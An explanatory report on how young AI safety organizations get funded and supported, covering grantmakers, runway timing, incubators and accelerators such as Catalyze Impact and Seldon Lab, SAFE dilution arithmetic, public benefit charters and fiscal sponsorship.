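# Incubators, fiscal sponsors and shared operations for young AI safety organizations

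## What stands between a first grant and lasting funding?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it happens inside AI companies, governments and universities, and a good deal in small independent organizations that depend on grants, such as research groups, policy institutes and training programs for new researchers.

A young AI safety organization usually grows in steps. One person gets an individual grant to try an idea, finds a collaborator or two, and raises seed funding, the first money raised for the organization itself (here roughly $50,000 to $300,000). To keep a permanent staff, the organization then needs institutional funding, which is renewable or multi-year support from a large foundation, a government or an investor. Between these two stages, it can run out of money while waiting for a funder's answer,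 or win a grant that it has no legal means to accept.

### Three services and a few legal forms

Three kinds of service are meant to help organizations get from a first grant to lasting funding. An incubator helps people start an organization, usually by offering co-founder matching, advice, a stipend and introductions to funders. An accelerator is similar, but it runs a short program for existing teams, usually for-profit ones, and often invests in return for a share of the company.

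A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers charitable money for a sponsored project, which has no charitable status of its own. If the project later moves into its own legal entity, the move is called a spin-out.

The third service is shared operations. Either an outside provider handles back-office work such as bookkeeping, payroll, contracts, hiring and compliance, or several organizations share an office and the staff who run it.

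Founders who want their own legal entity mostly choose between two forms, and the choice determines which funders can support them. A 501(c)(3) public charity has the US tax status that lets it receive tax-deductible donations and most foundation grants. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. It can take investment, often through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round.

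### Who funds each step

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years a well-known place to ask for a first grant. It pooled donors' money, and its managers mostly made grants part-time. EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism program that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they thought other work was more valuable and doubted that full-time grantmaking builds deep judgment. It adds that, for legal reasons, some of the grants they most wanted to make, to individuals, companies or work close to policy, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity behind the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and similar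 projects, and about $0.9 million seeds a successor.

That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000, and is trying to raise more. EA Funds is prioritizing quick replies but has not yet committed to a response time, and it warns that the first few months will be slower.

Founders can also try Manifund. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, describes it as a platform where individual "regranters" each hold a pool of money and direct it to publicly listed projects. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started a newer option, Lightcone Commons, in 2026. Evaluators rank projects by priority, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same project share the cost. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, announces plans for a round every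 three months and says the platform has imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so that one application can reach several funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a later source of funding, organizes a yearly main round of grants with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, part of it in separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It also considers applicants for a Speculation Grant, a faster payment that a single trusted grantmaker can approve. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so they help a young organization with fundraising but don't end its need to do it. Timaeus Research, for example,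 got a recommendation of $276,000, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge.

Government money reaches the field through the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. Business Today reported in February that a $7.5 million contribution from OpenAI would bring the fund above £27 million. Grantees may also get computing resources and expert guidance.

*Funding* calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in existential risk reduction. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, but it also publishes requests for proposals. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group it had helped to start (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That grant is larger than everything the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in nine years.

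| Funder | Step | Grant size | Time to an answer or to payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Individual grant | About $42,000 on average | Existing applicants only | EA Funds |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individual grant, seed | Typically under $150,000, rarely over $300,000 | No figure promised yet | EA Funds |
| Manifund | Individual grant, seed | Not given | Rolling applications | *Funding* |
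| Lightcone Commons | Individual grant and up | No fixed size; $15–25 million planned for the first round | Two months from deadline to recommendation, up to two more to payment | *Lightcone Commons* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Seed and up | $15,950 to about $2.0 million in 2025 | Six to eight months a round; most Speculation Grants paid within a month of approval | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
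| Alignment Project | Seed and up, for research projects | £50,000 to £1 million | Not given | Business Today |
| Coefficient Giving | Institutional | Not given; $36 million to Redwood Research | Not given | Smith |

The transition from small funders to large ones is poorly supported. EA Funds argues that large funders work at a scale where assessing small grants, or replying within weeks, is rarely practical. Its own fund expects to leave established organizations to those larger funders. Between the two, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Alignment Project make, or can make, grants of a few hundred thousand dollars, but they award money in rounds, which take time.

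### A team with ten months of money

A team that has $150,000 and spends $15,000 a month has a runway of ten months, meaning it can operate that long on the money it has. The last month it can safely apply to a funder is its runway minus the funder's decision time.

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, and payment comes after the announcement. If the round takes eight months, the team has to apply by the end of month two. By then it has spent $30,000, perhaps on setting up payroll and choosing a first experiment. The funder can judge the team only on its plan and the founders' earlier work.

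The timing of application deadlines can make this worse. The deadline for the 2026 main round was April 22. A team whose ten months of funding began on May 1, 2026 runs out of money at the end of February 2027, before the next main round closes if that round also has a spring deadline. A Speculation Grant could keep the team going, since the fund makes those all year. But many of the Speculation Grants in the 2025 list were between $20,000 and $40,000, and $30,000 would cover this team for only two months.

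Lightcone Commons is quicker. An application that arrives just before a deadline could bring money within four months, so the team could wait until month six to apply. Missing the deadline by even a day adds three months, so the last safe time to apply becomes month three.

These timelines leave little room for a rejection. The 2026 main round allows about five months between deadline and announcement. A team that applies in month two and is rejected in month seven has three months of funding left, less than one full Lightcone cycle. If a new hire raises spending to $20,000 a month from the start, the runway falls to seven and a half months, and a team facing an eight-month decision would have had to apply before its first grant arrived. Applying to several funders at once from the first month is sensible, but it takes time the team had planned to spend producing results.

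### Four reasons an organization closes

Most young organizations that fail after a first grant close when they run out of money, but a lack of money isn't always the underlying cause. At least four problems can lead to closure, and each calls for different help.

The plainest obstacle is that good work doesn't get funded in time. Incubators are the service that addresses this, through stipends and introductions. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, set up a donor circle in time for an early 2025 round, to give new nonprofits around $50,000 to $300,000 each. Each round features three to six proposals, mostly from teams that went through Catalyze's own program, so the circle helps other founders less. A fiscal sponsor does not solve this problem, because it administers money that the founders still have to raise.

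Sometimes a funder is willing but the team has no legal entity that can receive the money, a problem a fiscal sponsor can solve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires nonprofits to have charity status or a host that has it, and cannot recommend money to an individual researcher without a fiscal sponsor. In its 2025 round, the fund named Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, as the receiving charity for all or half of the money in eight recommendations. This obstacle may be shrinking. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the platform accepts applicants without charity status and has a company that signs contracts with them, although individual funders can still require a charity.

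A team can also have money and a legal home but lack management capacity. Somebody has to run payroll, hire people and keep to the terms of each grant, and founders who trained as researchers may never have done any of it. Shared operations staff can take over much of this work, and fiscal sponsors take over some. Neither can decide what the team should work on or settle a quarrel between co-founders. Only an incubator's advisers might help with that.

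Some work is weak, and funders are right to decline it. No service can fix that, though an incubator may help founders see early that an idea is poor and change it. A service that only keeps weak projects open does no good, even though its projects will have a high survival rate.

These causes are hard to tell apart from outside an organization, and often from inside it, because funders rarely give a reliable reason for a refusal. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives unusually frank reasons. The program received 654 applications and funded 42. It funds projects of many kinds, so this success rate is weak evidence about AI safety funding. It told the other 612 applicants that many had great ideas it could not fund, sometimes because it could not evaluate them in enough depth, sometimes because of conflicts of interest, and sometimes because it lacked the money. A founder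 therefore learns very little about the quality of the work from one rejection. A grant doesn't prove much either. EA Funds, for example, expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

### More money, but not yet and not for everyone

Coefficient Giving's funding is growing fast, but AI safety may receive little of the 2026 increase. In Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Smith says it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. However, EA Funds notes that Coefficient also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities, which work mainly on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. If Coefficient pays all of that within the year, it will account for most of the growth.

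The larger hopes depend on the personal wealth of people at AI companies. Berger told Smith in September that this wealth could bring "$40-ish billion" a year into American philanthropy. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff at the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners give away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* gives her full range as $37–100 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly treats Berger's number as a projection that depends on both listings, not a commitment.

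Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts its valuation at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that commitment at $112 billion, based on the offer price.

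Most of this money is still in unsold shares. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but according to KSL, many cannot sell or give away the bulk until spring 2027. Share prices may fall before then; WGCU notes that the Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October. Pledges can also go unfulfilled. Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant who welcomed the founders' promise, told Spear's before the listing that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed".

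Nobody has earmarked the money for AI safety, either, let alone for teams of three. Global health and animal welfare groups are seeking funding from the same donors. EA Funds argues that the field lacks organizations able to absorb a large influx of money, so funders should start more now. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is raising money for a fund that does this, but its point about timing holds regardless. A team that starts in December 2026 with ten months of funding will run out in September 2027. For donors whose shares unlock in the spring, that would leave a few months to sell, choose a fund and have it run a grant round.

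## What do incubators and accelerators do for founders?

Researchers who want to start an organization often know what they want to study but not how to hire people or raise money, and many have no cofounder. An incubator tries to fix both problems in a few months. Catalyze Impact's pilot, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, is a useful case because Catalyze had published a detailed plan a year earlier, so readers can compare the plan with the pilot.

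### Twenty people in London

Before it became an incubator, Catalyze Impact first advertised for co-founders to help people become independent AI safety researchers and to support those who already were. By late 2023 it saw independent research as part of the problem. Its funding proposal on Manifund argued that the field had too few research jobs, so talented people worked alone or took jobs outside AI safety, and senior people with a mortgage and a family could hardly afford to work alone. New organizations, it argued, would create jobs for these people.

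Catalyze Impact modeled its program on Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. It planned to take up to 20 people for three months in the first half of 2024. They would spend the first month online, attending workshops on subjects like fundraising and research management and doing assignments together to find out who worked well with whom. They would then spend two months in London, ideally at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, building their organizations with help from mentors. At the end they would present their proposals to a group of seed funders.

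Catalyze wanted at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs, so it could pair them as co-founders. The researchers would bring the ideas, and a panel of outside experts with differing views would help judge how promising each one was. The entrepreneurs needed about two years' experience managing projects. Everyone had to be easy to work with, because Catalyze thought a bad match between co-founders was one of the likelier reasons an organization would achieve little. Its target was for three in five participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the program ended.

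### What the pilot kept and what it cut

By mid-2024 Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000 of the $635,000 in its original budget, enough for what it called an adjusted version of the program. It accepted applications until September and counted more than 200 applicants. Applicants could be researchers or engineers, generalists with skills in areas like finance or hiring, or people with some of both. The program asked them for either a preliminary plan for a research organization or a willingness to work on somebody else's.

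The online phase, in November and December, consisted mainly of joint projects. Participants developed a research proposal together and saw how they got on, so they could discover a bad match before going to the much greater trouble of registering a charity. At the end of the phase, participants chose whether to continue with the co-founder they had found, and Catalyze chose whether to take the pair to London.

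Those who continued met in London in January 2025. By then Catalyze Impact had mostly stopped setting the agenda, and founders worked on whatever their organization needed next. They could book office hours with mentors and advisers, request a stipend, and meet other people working on AI safety in the city. Catalyze scheduled its donor circle's funding round for early February, along with a pitch event for companies. Donors could pick projects themselves or let an independent expert decide.

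The biggest cut was to the time in London, which Catalyze had planned as two months and now advertised as one. In 2023 it had warned that more online work would make it harder to judge co-founder fit, and that a shorter program would leave little time to prepare for a first fundraising round. The 2023 budget included a stipend of $2,400 a month for every participant for three months, which Catalyze already considered low. In the pilot, Catalyze offered a stipend as part of the London phase, but founders had to request it. People with a mortgage and a family, the group Catalyze had worried about, would have found it hard to join on those terms, though they might still take a job later at one of the new organizations.

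The co-founder matching looks uneven. Catalyze Impact's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* names a single founder for at least seven of the eleven organizations that took part. A sole founder can still have a team, and Catalyze's target counted participants, so this doesn't show whether the target was met. Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta are listed separately, each with a plan to automate AI safety research, but Catalyze Impact later reported that they had co-founded a single organization, Coordinal Research. Mehta named the matching as one of the things that led to it.

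Not all eleven began in the program. Catalyze was closer to an accelerator for teams like TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware. TamperSec had been working full-time since September 2024, had already built two versions of its product, and had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programs.

Three of the eleven teams were for-profit companies at the end of the program, and at least three others still described themselves as "most likely" nonprofits. Mentors can help founders choose between the two. The teams also had to decide how much money to ask for. Anchor Research, which tests whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days or weeks, wanted $50,000 to $200,000. At least six of the others wanted more than $300,000, the top of the donor circle's range, so most of the teams could expect to keep fundraising after the program even if the circle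 funded them.

It isn't clear when founders could next join a Catalyze Impact cohort. In September 2025 Catalyze was hiring two people and planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. In March 2026 the *Funding* directory listed it as closed to applications, which could mean a pause between cohorts or a change of model. Catalyze may now help founders one at a time, as it did before the pilot, when it ran a one-week design sprint for a new organization and advised several other founders.

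### Ryan Kidd's reasons and reservations

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of the AI safety research training program MATS, was an early backer of Catalyze Impact. He was also a Manifund regranter in 2023. In a public comment on Catalyze's proposal, he explained his doubts about the grant as carefully as his reasons for making it.

Kidd thought the field needed more organizations to employ the people that programs like his were training. He also wanted more groups that test and audit AI systems, more competent people to start government-funded and commercial safety organizations, and more bets on neglected research ideas. Many MATS researchers had told him they wanted to found something, but most had no business experience and knew no suitable co-founder. Catalyze proposed to fill both gaps.

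Catalyze needed about $5,000 a month to keep going, so Kidd settled on a small grant of $15,000, enough for three months while larger funders made up their minds. He didn't want the incubator to fail over a short-term shortage of cash, a problem it shared with the organizations it hoped to help.

His first reservation was that two of the team's three members had little experience of founding or growing organizations, and nobody in the core team had much experience of AI safety grantmaking, which is relevant to choosing between research proposals. He also worried that Catalyze might help projects that advance AI capabilities more than safety, and doubted whether the field had enough high-level research talent to produce many viable organizations right away. He advised Catalyze to run a small version first and see what the founders and their funders were like before spending heavily. Catalyze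 was short of money, which pushed it to start small anyway.

Kidd disclosed several conflicts of interest. He advised Catalyze without pay, sat on the board of LISA, where Catalyze hoped to run the program, and expected many participants to come from MATS, whose funders might count successful alumni in its favor. His comment is good evidence of what MATS researchers lacked, but weaker evidence that Catalyze was the right group to provide it.

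### A for-profit route through Seldon Lab

Founders with something to sell can choose an accelerator instead. Seldon Labs (usually called Seldon Lab) runs one in San Francisco for startups building AI security and assurance tools, which protect AI systems or check that they behave as promised. Its co-founders are Finn Metz, who has worked in venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, who also co-founded the research group Apart Research.

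The first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. *Build the Future of AI Safety*, which appears to be an early version of Seldon's website, describes the first cohort as invitation-only and offers $500,000 to $1 million per company "at standard terms".

Seldon took open applications for its second batch, scheduled for January to April 2026. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, it wanted highly technical founders, especially former OpenAI or Anthropic employees and people with deep expertise in AI, cryptography, hardware or distributed systems. Their companies could work on anything from limits on computing power to AI insurance. Solo founders could apply, but Seldon preferred teams, and everyone had to be in San Francisco full-time for three months. Each startup could receive up to $500,000, office space, weekly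 events with other founders, and introductions to customers and investors.

According to the board, AI wrote that summary, so a founder should confirm the terms. The listed investment is a maximum, and a company may receive less. Seldon planned for five to ten teams, and ten investments at the maximum would total $5 million. While recruiting the teams, Seldon was raising money on Manifund to pay for investments in the batch. Neither the listing nor Seldon's proposal gives the share of each company that Seldon receives.

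Six teams finished the batch. Seldon Lab invited guests to a demo day on April 16, where the startups would pitch and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, would speak. One team, Luthien, builds tools to keep AI systems under control even if they try to cause harm. It had already gone through Catalyze's pilot, so a team can do one program after the other.

When asked on Manifund what difference the first batch had made, Kran said Seldon Labs had blocked a "predatory" investor, helped companies re-incorporate as public benefit corporations, influenced product decisions and helped with hiring. A founder with a research background might not think to ask for this kind of help. Kran conceded that Seldon Labs had less influence over strategy, because the founders had strong and mostly good opinions of their own. He was raising money when he wrote this, but the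 admission makes his other claims a little more believable.

For a young organization short of money, introductions to customers may help more than mentoring, because income from customers doesn't depend on the timing of a grant round. These introductions only help founders whose work somebody wants to buy, and much AI safety research has no obvious customer.

### What a SAFE costs the founders

Accelerators often invest through a SAFE. Suppose that one puts in $100,000 at a post-money valuation cap of $2 million. The cap is the highest company value at which the investor's money will turn into shares, and "post-money" means that this value already includes the money from the SAFE. In Goez, in *Evaluating a Post-Money SAFE for Your B2B AI Startup*, the rule for the investor's share is to divide the investment by the cap:

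$100,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 5%

A SAFE has no interest or repayment date, so the company can spend the whole $100,000 on its work. The money converts into shares at the next priced round, when new investors buy shares at an agreed price.

Say the company has 10 million shares by then, including the ones it owes the accelerator. The accelerator's price is $2 million divided by 10 million, or $0.20 a share, so its $100,000 becomes 500,000 shares, which is 5%. The new investors value the company at $8 million before their money goes in, so they pay $0.80 a share, and their $2 million buys 2.5 million new shares. The total is now 12.5 million, and the accelerator's 500,000 shares are 4% of it. If the founders held all the rest, their stake has dropped from 95% to 76%.

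The accelerator paid a quarter of the new investors' price because it took a risk earlier. If the company had done badly and the new investors had valued it at only $1 million, the cap wouldn't have mattered, because a standard SAFE converts at whichever price is lower. The accelerator would have received 10% before the new money diluted it. Founders who think of the 5% as fixed can end up giving away more of the company than they expected.

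Goez also warns against signing several SAFEs without adding them up. If the founders in our example take another $250,000 at a $4 million cap, they will have promised another 6.25%, for a total of 11.25%. With post-money SAFEs, the second SAFE reduces the founders' share but not the first investor's 5%.

The cap greatly affects how much equity founders give up for the same investment. The Safe AI Fund, which Ralston set up, also invests $100,000 through a SAFE, but McKay reports a $10 million cap in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Granted AI, a grant directory, describes that cap as post-money, which would make the fund's share 1%. If an accelerator asks for 5% for the same $100,000, founders have to decide whether three months of office space, advice and introductions are worth the extra 4%.

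### What a charter can and can't prevent

A SAFE pays its holder very little if the company stays small. The holder gains when the company raises a priced round or is acquired, so an investor has a reason to push for growth whether or not it improves safety. Seldon Labs says one of the most likely ways its program could fail is that some companies drift away from safety-critical problems despite its guidance. Backers would then still get several competent teams, but those teams would have less impact.

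Startups usually drift away from safety work without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a startup might sell software that detects dangerous behavior by AI agents. Its largest customer asks for a feature that tracks what the agents cost to run. The feature sells well, and other customers ask for more like it. A year later the company is doing fine, but most of its engineers work on cost tracking and it has nearly stopped working on safety.

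Incorporating as a public benefit corporation gives founders some protection. Delaware law, which governs many US startups because they incorporate there, requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its board can therefore defend turning down a profitable contract for safety reasons more easily in court than an ordinary company's board could.

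But the law doesn't require the board to reject the contract. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so a worried customer or researcher can't enforce the purpose. Shareholders can also vote to change the charter or sell the company. A vague purpose gives even less protection, since a company could claim that almost any AI product makes AI "beneficial".

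Much depends on who holds the votes and who sits on the board. In its 2023 plan, Catalyze Impact proposed to help founders vet investors and board members and write a protective charter. Vetting matters because keeping a bad investor out is easier than arguing with one who already has a vote. Kran guessed that the predatory investor in his story might have had a 40% chance of destroying the company's mission within two years, but he doesn't explain the number, so it is weak evidence.

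Accelerators add to the pressure. Kran lists changes to "more viable business models" among the ways Seldon helped its companies. A better business model can keep a safety company alive or be its first step toward cost tracking. The selection may begin before an accelerator admits a startup. Many useful safety tools will never have a market large enough for venture capital, but BlueDot Impact promised to teach prospective applicants at its *Inside Seldon Lab* event how to present defensive technology as something that could grow that large.

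A worse kind of drift occurs when a safety organization ends up speeding up AI development. Catalyze thought this unlikely, while Kidd listed it among his main reservations. Thibodeau's original company shows how hard the risk is to judge. It was a public benefit corporation that planned to automate safety research and later apply the same tools to other fields. According to Catalyze Impact, he intended to keep part of the technology private, both to prevent misuse and to protect the company's competitive position. Both reasons initially supported keeping it private, but if they later conflicted, a public benefit charter wouldn't settle which one the directors should follow.

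### Other places to apply

Several other programs are designed for AI safety founders at different stages. BlueDot Impact, best known for its AI safety courses, runs *Incubator Week* for those at the earliest stage. Two people who are considering founding something spend five days in San Francisco working on a real problem to find out whether they want to. BlueDot argues that asking a friend for a week is much easier than asking them to co-found an organization.

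For people further along, the Safe AI Fund offers money and personal advice. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises to work closely with every startup, including through weekly office hours on priorities, customers and fundraising. McKay adds that Ralston coaches startups on applying to Y Combinator, so the fund can also help them get into a larger accelerator.

The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a program that turns scientists and engineers into founders and now has an AI safety track. Fifty Years says the program has helped launch 78 companies, but most of them predate that track. Austin Chen of Manifund started Surplus in 2026 for software projects, as Chen describes in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Surplus encourages founders to set up for-profit companies because such companies get faster feedback on whether their work is useful.

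The startup incubator Entrepreneur First runs def/acc, a program for "defensive" technology that TamperSec went through. *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, cautions that startups in this broad category could include makers of autonomous weapons or medical software, which may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. According to the *Founder Toolkit*, Halcyon Futures looks for leaders in business, policy and academia and helps them start ambitious AI safety projects. The toolkit also lists the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organizations that steer powerful technology away from large-scale risks.

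| Program | Best suited to | What it offers | Applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator Week | Two people unsure about founding | Five days in San Francisco, expenses paid, up to $200,000 in grants | Next round not yet announced | BlueDot Impact |
| Safe AI Fund | Early-stage companies | $100,000 through a SAFE, weekly advice | Open all year, as of March 2026 | McKay; *Funding* |
| 5050 | Scientists and engineers | 12–14 week program | Closed in March 2026 | *Funding* |
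| Surplus | Software projects | Incubation, pitch to investors and philanthropic funders | Opened in 2026 | Surplus; Chen |
| def/acc | Defensive technology companies | Incubation program | Closed in March 2026 | *Funding* |
| Halcyon Futures | Established leaders | Help with starting a project | Open all year, as of March 2026 | *Funding* |
| Future of Life Foundation | Founders of new organizations | Incubation | Closed in March 2026 | *Funding* |

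Most of these programs accept applications in rounds, as many funders do. In March 2026, Catalyze, Seldon, 5050, def/acc and the Future of Life Foundation were all closed to applications. A researcher who needed a co-founder that month and wasn't a prominent figure in business or policy had few options.

### More organizations or bigger ones?

All these programs assume that the field should have more organizations. The obvious alternative is to direct the same people and money to organizations that already work well.

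Catalyze Impact's original case for incubating new organizations was that existing ones weren't growing fast enough to employ the available talent and shouldn't be expected to, because growth is hard and sometimes bad for them. The *Founder Toolkit* makes the same point with the post *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, which argues that extra layers of middle management tend to harm an organization. This is a fair objection to expanding a laboratory of 500 people, but it applies much less to a research group of six that wants to grow to twelve, which could grow a good deal before it needed a second layer of managers. Many AI safety organizations are closer in size to the small group.

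New organizations also duplicate a lot of each other's work. Perhaps three support staff could handle payroll, hiring and fundraising for one organization of 30 researchers. If those researchers instead worked in ten teams of three, and each team spent half of one person's time on these tasks, the field would lose five researchers' worth of time, and they would probably do the work less well than specialists. These numbers are made up, but it's hard to choose realistic ones that make ten teams use less staff time. Fiscal sponsors and shared operations staff can take over some of the work, but fundraising is harder to hand over because funders want to talk to the founders.

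The field may also have too few people who can lead research, in which case a new organization may take one from an existing group or go without. Kidd wanted more organizations, but his doubt about high-level talent suggests the same concern. Catalyze answered that senior people from other fields would come once there were good jobs for them. That seems right for the second or third senior hire, but it doesn't explain who leads the organization on the first day, before it has any jobs to offer. In the pilot, that was usually one founder.

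Supporters can reply that some able people will only lead their own project. A researcher with an unusual idea may not be willing to manage somebody else's agenda, and an existing organization may not want the idea. If so, without a new organization these people would work independently or join an AI company, rather than help an existing organization grow. Seldon worries about losing founders this way, since promising applicants may join AI labs instead. How often this happens is probably the most important unknown in the dispute, and the published case for incubators contains little evidence on it. Catalyze based its 2023 view partly on conversations with people who wanted to found organizations, and their views are weak evidence of whether they would have been happy as employees.

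Most new organizations will have an untested founder, and funders can't easily tell which ones are good. An incubator at least offers a cheap way to test them, with a few weeks of joint projects, then a decision, then a small grant. But Catalyze listed the risk that its program would take up the time of talented people who could have used it better elsewhere.

A stronger argument for incubators is that they add variety. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so a handful of organizations shouldn't decide what everyone studies. Incubators only partly solve this problem, because their experts choose among the applicants and their graduates then need money from many of the same funders. Still, the eleven organizations in Catalyze Impact's pilot were varied. Catalyze Impact set out to incubate technical research groups, but the pilot included a maker of secure hardware, a project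 to emulate whole brains, and More Light, which protects people inside AI companies who report wrongdoing. Two founders, however, had almost the same plan for automated research. One of them expected over 99% of his employees to be AIs, although the program began in response to a shortage of jobs.

A new organization makes the most sense in cases like More Light. A research institute that collaborates with AI companies would find it awkward to help an employee take legal action against one of them, and it has no lawyers or security experts to spare. TamperSec needed hardware engineers and investors, which few research nonprofits have. The case for a new organization is much weaker when a team wants to run the same sort of experiments as an established group, and a funder could reasonably ask why the team's members haven't applied for jobs there.

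## How does fiscal sponsorship work?

A founder can leave an incubator with a plan and an interested funder and still need a charity to receive the grant. In the most common form of fiscal sponsorship, the charity takes over the whole project, though founders sometimes think they are only borrowing its bank account.

### Where a $200,000 grant goes

Suppose two researchers in California want to test whether AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being evaluated. A foundation offers $200,000 for a year's work. The researchers have no company, so they approach a sponsor that uses Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, in which a project becomes legally part of the sponsor.

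The researchers and the sponsor first sign an agreement. *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide from a legal clinic at Northeastern University School of Law, recommends that the agreement cover each side's duties, the fee, financial reports and the terms for leaving. At this stage the foundation still owns all the money.

The foundation and the sponsor then sign the grant agreement. The researchers probably wrote the proposal, but they aren't a party to the grant. Under the rules of one US grantmaker, the Bush Foundation, the sponsor is the grantee and receives the funds (*Fiscal sponsorship information*). If somebody misspends the money, the foundation will raise it with the sponsor.

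Once the transfer arrives, the sponsor owns the $200,000, but it tracks the project's balance separately and must respect the purpose of the grant. The sponsor also owns anything the project earns, according to Pittsburgh Foundation's *Deep Dive Fiscal Sponsorship* (2025). Tax filings name the sponsor as the grant recipient. For example, Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a profile drawn from those filings, lists the sponsor Ashgro as the recipient of a $57,367 grant in 2024 for AI Safety Camp, a training program for new researchers.

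The sponsor deducts its fee. At 7%, for example, that would be $14,000, leaving $186,000 for the project.

To draw a salary, the researchers become the sponsor's employees. If each earns $70,000, the sponsor also owes 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $5,355 a person. Payroll for the two costs $150,710, which leaves $35,290 for health insurance, computing and travel. The sponsor signs the employment contracts, withholds income tax and pays any penalties for filing errors. If a researcher sues over a dismissal, the sponsor is normally the defendant.

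The sponsor also signs the cloud computing contract, because the project isn't a legal entity and can't sign contracts. A researcher who signs without the sponsor's authority may be personally liable for the bill. The project lead still decides most purchases, and the sponsor checks and pays for them. Ashgro's *FAQs* mention an online portal where leads can see how much money they have left.

At the end of the year, the researchers write up their results, and the sponsor tells the foundation how the money was spent. The sponsor also reports the work in its own tax return. In 2023, for example, Convergence Analysis, a research charity that hosts outside teams, reported the Modeling Cooperation team's work as one of its own programs (Impala, *Convergence Analysis*).

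### Why the sponsor has to keep control

US taxpayers can deduct gifts to a charity but not gifts to individual researchers. If a fiscal sponsor has promised to forward every dollar to the researchers, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could ignore the sponsor and treat the researchers as the real recipients. Lawyers call such a sponsor a conduit. The IRS rejected deductions for gifts through a conduit in a 1963 ruling about US charities that raised money for foreign ones, and the same reasoning applies to fiscal sponsors.

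A donor who gave through a conduit could lose the deduction. A private foundation that did so would have made a grant to a recipient that isn't a charity, which US law allows only with extra oversight. Northeastern University School of Law warns that a sponsor could lose its tax-exempt status if it supervises a project poorly and the project spends money on non-charitable purposes. That would also put every other project under the sponsor at risk.

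The sponsor therefore needs a charitable purpose of its own that the project advances, and real authority over the money. Petit, in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, agrees that projects are right to value the administrative help, but explains that donations are deductible because the sponsor uses its own judgment to further its own purposes, not because it provides that help. A fiscal agent, by contrast, usually holds money for somebody else and follows that person's instructions. The Bush Foundation won't fund fiscal agency arrangements.

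Sponsors still tend to leave founders alone. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also sponsors outside projects, tells founders that they keep their autonomy and decision-making authority while it provides fiduciary oversight. This is plausible day to day, since a sponsor's finance staff don't have the time or knowledge to redesign an experiment. But under Model A, the sponsor is delegating its authority and can take it back, so a founder can't be guaranteed the final say on spending.

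Some limits don't depend on the sponsor's judgment. Ashgro can't host a campaign for a candidate, even one who promises to regulate AI, and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. It can host nonpartisan policy research. An AI governance group that expects to spend most of its time lobbying for a bill should look for a different legal form.

### When the project has its own entity

Under Model C, the team has a separate entity, such as a company or a nonprofit corporation without tax-exempt status, and the sponsor makes grants to it. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*, the entity applies to the sponsor, which vets and approves it before making any grant. They sign a grant agreement that commits the entity to the charitable purpose and to regular reports.

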